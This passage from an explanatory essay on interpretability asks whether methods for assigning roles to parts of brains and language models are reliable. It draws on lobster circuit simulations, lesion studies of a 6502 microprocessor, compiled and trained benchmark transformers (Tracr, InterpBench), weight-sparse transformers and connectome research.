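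Most synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum in a circuit that passed. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of those circuits and is also weak in real animals. So "LP fires before PY" is true of every working circuit, but most claims about how strong a connection has to be would be true of only some. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result from newer simulations, in which the cells always fired in the same order although seven of 15 parameters spanned over 94% of their allowed range.

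Real animals vary less than the simulations, but *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) still reports two- to sixfold differences in many of the properties that matter for the rhythm. Crabs kept the rhythm through large changes in temperature and acidity, and only extreme changes made it fail in ways that revealed the differences between individual crabs. Two neural networks that do equally well on ordinary prompts might likewise fail differently on unusual ones.

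The same circuit in one animal can also do different jobs. Prinz and colleagues note that neuromodulators make the pyloric network produce many different patterns. *Interrogating theoretical models of neural computation with emergent property inference* describes a neuron, IC, that can join either the fast pyloric rhythm or a slower one that drives chewing, depending on which neuromodulators are present. An instruction in a prompt affects a language model's attention heads in a somewhat similar way, but it changes only their activity, while neuromodulators change the properties of the cells and synapses.

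### Wording the claim

A role claim should name the model, the prompts and the intervention, and mention any test that the part failed. For the Qwen head, a weak version would be:

> Head 0 in the first layer performs time arithmetic.

This could mean any of the four things that Quirke tested, and it suggests that the head does the same in other prompts and models. A careful version would be:

Removing five attention heads together from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct impairs its performance on 25 templated questions about clock times more than on five other kinds of question. One of these heads is head 0 in the first layer. Restoring that head's activity over the prompt repairs 82% of the damage from removing it. Copying its activity from addition questions into subtraction questions has no effect specific to addition.

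The careful version of the claim is longer, but later tests can broaden it one condition at a time. If the first two results also held for reworded questions, the claim would no longer need to mention templates. If they held in several retrained copies of Qwen, with heads matched by function rather than by head number, the claim could cover the architecture and training method as well as this one model.

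## Trying the methods on systems whose workings are known

Nobody knows for certain what most parts of a brain or a language model do, so a method can assign a part the wrong role without anyone noticing. Researchers can find out how often that happens by trying the method on a system they already understand because engineers designed it or trained it to work in a known way.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

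Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers and games consoles. Another team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed it through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on those connections can run old video games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment.

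Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. It does arithmetic with adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether the methods would lead to anything like this description. The "behaviours" they studied were the opening seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

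For the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.)

If breaking a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, the game needs that transistor, but it would be a mistake to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". This is true even if breaking another transistor stops only Space Invaders, so that the two results form a double dissociation. Each transistor does a small job, such as part of an addition, and a game's code determines which of these jobs the game needs. Suppose that, of the games tested, only Donkey Kong has opening code that subtracts one number from another. Breaking a transistor used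 only in subtraction would then stop only Donkey Kong among those games, but it would also stop any other program that subtracts.

Tuning curves were just as misleading. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate in Space Invaders against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clear peak, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting it. Jonas and Kording suspect that the activity of these transistors depended on the stage of the game, which happened to correlate with brightness.

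Some other methods produced true findings, but none that led to the adders. One reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and its signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Another inferred which regions influence which. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Average activity in patches of the chip also showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, although they were only a by-product of the computation.

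### Is a chip a fair test?

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in how they respond to the same situation, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and change as they learn. These differences mostly make the chip easier to analyze than a brain. Jonas and Kording point out that the chip has only one type of transistor, always behaves the same way and allows any intervention. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador largely agreed with them that current methods might never show how the brain computes.

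Sejnowski also pointed out that a chip can run any program, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". This objection is harder to answer, because evolution and learning can give neurons a role in one behaviour, as the AgRP neurons have in hunger, so a lesion that affects only one behaviour is less likely to mislead. A trained language model is closer to a brain than to a chip here, because training shapes its weights for the tasks it does. But a prompt also works a little like a program, so a head that seems specific to one task could still do a more general job, like the transistors that seemed specific to Donkey Kong.

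Better experiments would have helped too. Jonas and Kording say that the lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, such as by making it repeat one calculation. They could also have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests setting the voltages on a single transistor and measuring the result, then doing the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, and so on up to whole modules. This would probably work on the chip. Benster doubts that it would be as easy in a brain, because nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a hierarchy of them.

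Another response is to remove several parts at once. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a small network that played Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 made little difference, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection or neuron.

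To sort this out, they calculated Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is the average drop in score when it is removed, over many random orders of removing the parts one by one. Suppose either of two parts can do a job worth 10 points. Removing one leaves the score unchanged, but then removing the other lowers it by 10. Each part is removed second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 5. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron.

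Shapley values handle redundancy better than single lesions do, but they wouldn't have corrected the mistake about the Donkey Kong transistor. A more accurate measure of how much a game depends on a transistor doesn't show that the transistor helps to subtract.

Jonas and Kording also hoped that others would use the chip to test new methods, and some have. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) perturbed single transistors to find out which ones affect which others. In one short period, only around 300 of 36,000 pairs were causally connected, so a method that infers causes from recordings has to pick out a few real connections from many possible ones.

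### Transformers with a known answer

A chip is a poor substitute for a transformer, so interpretability researchers have built transformers whose workings they know. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into a transformer's weights. Steps that work on each position separately become MLP blocks, and steps that select positions and average their values become attention heads.

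One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x".

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this token "x"? (MLP block) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far (attention head) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The MLP block writes the first row into its own direction of the residual stream. A later attention head attends equally to every token so far, averages their first-row values and writes the result, the second row, into another direction. Anyone who tests a circuit-finding method on this model therefore knows which parts the method should find.

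Compiled models are very unlike trained ones. Every variable has its own directions, so there is no superposition, and most of the weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compressed residual stream. In this example, they reduced the residual stream from 14 numbers to 6 without making the model less accurate.

After compression, a model compiled from a program that sorts numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's (the average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The compressed model seems to have stored each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original had a separate direction for each position. Compression made the model more realistic, but the program no longer described exactly how it worked. Lindner and colleagues say that passing a test on a compiled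 model should be a "minimum bar" for a method.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained models to contain a known circuit instead. They assigned each step of an algorithm to particular heads or MLP blocks, then trained the model with interchange interventions until swapping the activity of an assigned part always had the effect expected from the algorithm. Unassigned parts could still influence the answer, and often did, so the researchers also penalised any change in the output when they swapped the activity of those parts. Of the 86 small transformers in the resulting collection, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of the circuit for Mary and John.

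The team used 16 of the models to compare five ways of finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections between parts, and its score is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it.

| Method | Compared with ACDC |
|---|---|
| ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them | – |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | No significant difference |
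| Learned mask over connections | Significantly worse |
| Learned mask over parts | Significantly worse |
| Plain attribution patching | Significantly worse |

An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had found by hand, rated ACDC and the learned mask over parts about equally. On these models, whose circuits are known, a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen mask score about 74% of the time, a difference the earlier comparison did not show. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that integrated gradients are as good as ACDC, but 16 models are too few to show that the two methods are equal. In one model, every method except plain attribution patching beat ACDC.

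Plain attribution patching may have done poorly partly because of how the team made the models. The models' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until every interchange test succeeded, and an ordinary model might not have this problem. But gradients at a single point also did worse than averaged gradients on the benchmark of real language models, so the weakness is probably not limited to these networks.

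The InterpBench models resemble ordinary ones more than Tracr's do. Their weights have a similar spread of values to those of normally trained models, and removing the parts that ACDC rejects changes their accuracy in a more similar way. But each model is tiny and does only one task. The circuits treated as the correct answers may also be slightly wrong. Setting parts with no assigned role to zero sometimes changed the output, though setting them to their average activity did not. This may only be because zero is an unnatural value for those parts.

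### Forcing most weights to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, describes models trained to predict Python code with only a few connections per neuron. The researchers didn't decide in advance how the models should work. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

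The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they trained a mask that switches off as many nodes as possible, by fixing them at their average activity, while keeping enough for the model to still do the task. A node is a neuron or a single number that a block reads or writes. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

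One circuit closes strings in Python code. A string can start with a single or double quotation mark but must end with the same kind. Two neurons in the first MLP block detect the opening mark.

| Opening mark | "Quote detector" neuron | "Quote type" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Double | Positive | Positive |
| Single | Positive | Negative |

A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening quotation mark. It uses the quote type as its value, so it carries forward a positive number for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. Later weights turn that number into the matching closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only those 9.

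Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

Another circuit gives better evidence because it led to a correct prediction of a mistake. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.04 among 50. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

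The disadvantage of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. If the total size stays fixed, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

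They have therefore started to use sparse models to study dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on colons and new lines had a weaker effect, and the team calls these results preliminary.

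### Does the small circuit show what the full model does?

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits than dense ones, although on one of three tasks only two of the sparse models did. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but four further tests suggested that they could misrepresent the full model.

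One test used a nonsense task. After a clause about a woman, the circuit had to continue with "when" instead of "she", and after a clause about a man, with "is" instead of "he". The mask found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version needed only about 10, so real behaviour was easier to find. But there is no reason for the full model to contain a circuit for the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled one from parts that normally do other things.

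In another case, a head that attended strongly to the person's name in the full model attended equally to every token in the pruned circuit. It still worked because the only values left in the circuit were large for names and tiny for everything else. A description of the pruned circuit would therefore leave out the full model's step of finding the name.

Some nodes also had different meanings in the pruned circuit and the full model. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit. It can't have had that role in the full model, because its activity at the end of a sentence there didn't show whether the sentence was a question.

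The clearest failure came from new prompts. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model had to continue with the pronoun for the first person, here "him". The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by finding the first person's gender, or by finding the second person's gender and giving the opposite pronoun. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 searches from different starting points, 77 produced a circuit that met the target, but many of those circuits failed almost completely on same-gender sentences.

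These results cast doubt on the search, but not necessarily on sparse training, and they don't transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits. In the replication, the researcher set unused nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. The OpenAI team checked its string and bracket circuits by hand, and used the bracket circuit to correctly predict how the full model would fail. The 16-fold difference in size is less certain because it comes from the automatic search. If the search can build small circuits that the model doesn't use, a smaller circuit isn't always a better explanation.

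### When the wiring is known but the functions are not

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain, or part of one, and the connections between them. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

This map hasn't explained the worm's behaviour, partly because it shows where synapses are but not how strong they are or, in general, whether they excite or inhibit. It also leaves out chemical signals that travel between neurons without a synapse. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because of those signals.

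The microprocessor shows that filling these gaps wouldn't be enough. Its map is complete and every transistor's behaviour is known, so the simulation is essentially perfect. Yet when Jonas and Kording examined a program's analysis of the wiring in one region, they found that it had only sorted the transistors into "types". Some of these matched real functions, such as holding a value between clock ticks, but the types didn't explain how the chip computes.

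Lappalainen's model of the fly's visual system predicted cells' responses much better, although its wiring map had the same kind of gaps as the worm's. Training the model to detect motion filled those gaps, because only some values of the cells' unknown properties would let a network with that wiring do the task.

The fly's visual system also helped because it repeats the same cell types across the visual field. The team assumed that all cells of a type share the same properties, so a model with more than 45,000 cells had only 734 parameters to set in training. Most of the worm's cell types have only a few members, so the same assumption would reduce the number of parameters much less.

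The choice of task depended on decades of earlier research on how flies detect motion. Nobody has a comparable task for the worm's whole nervous system, which controls feeding, movement, egg-laying and much else with the same few hundred cells.
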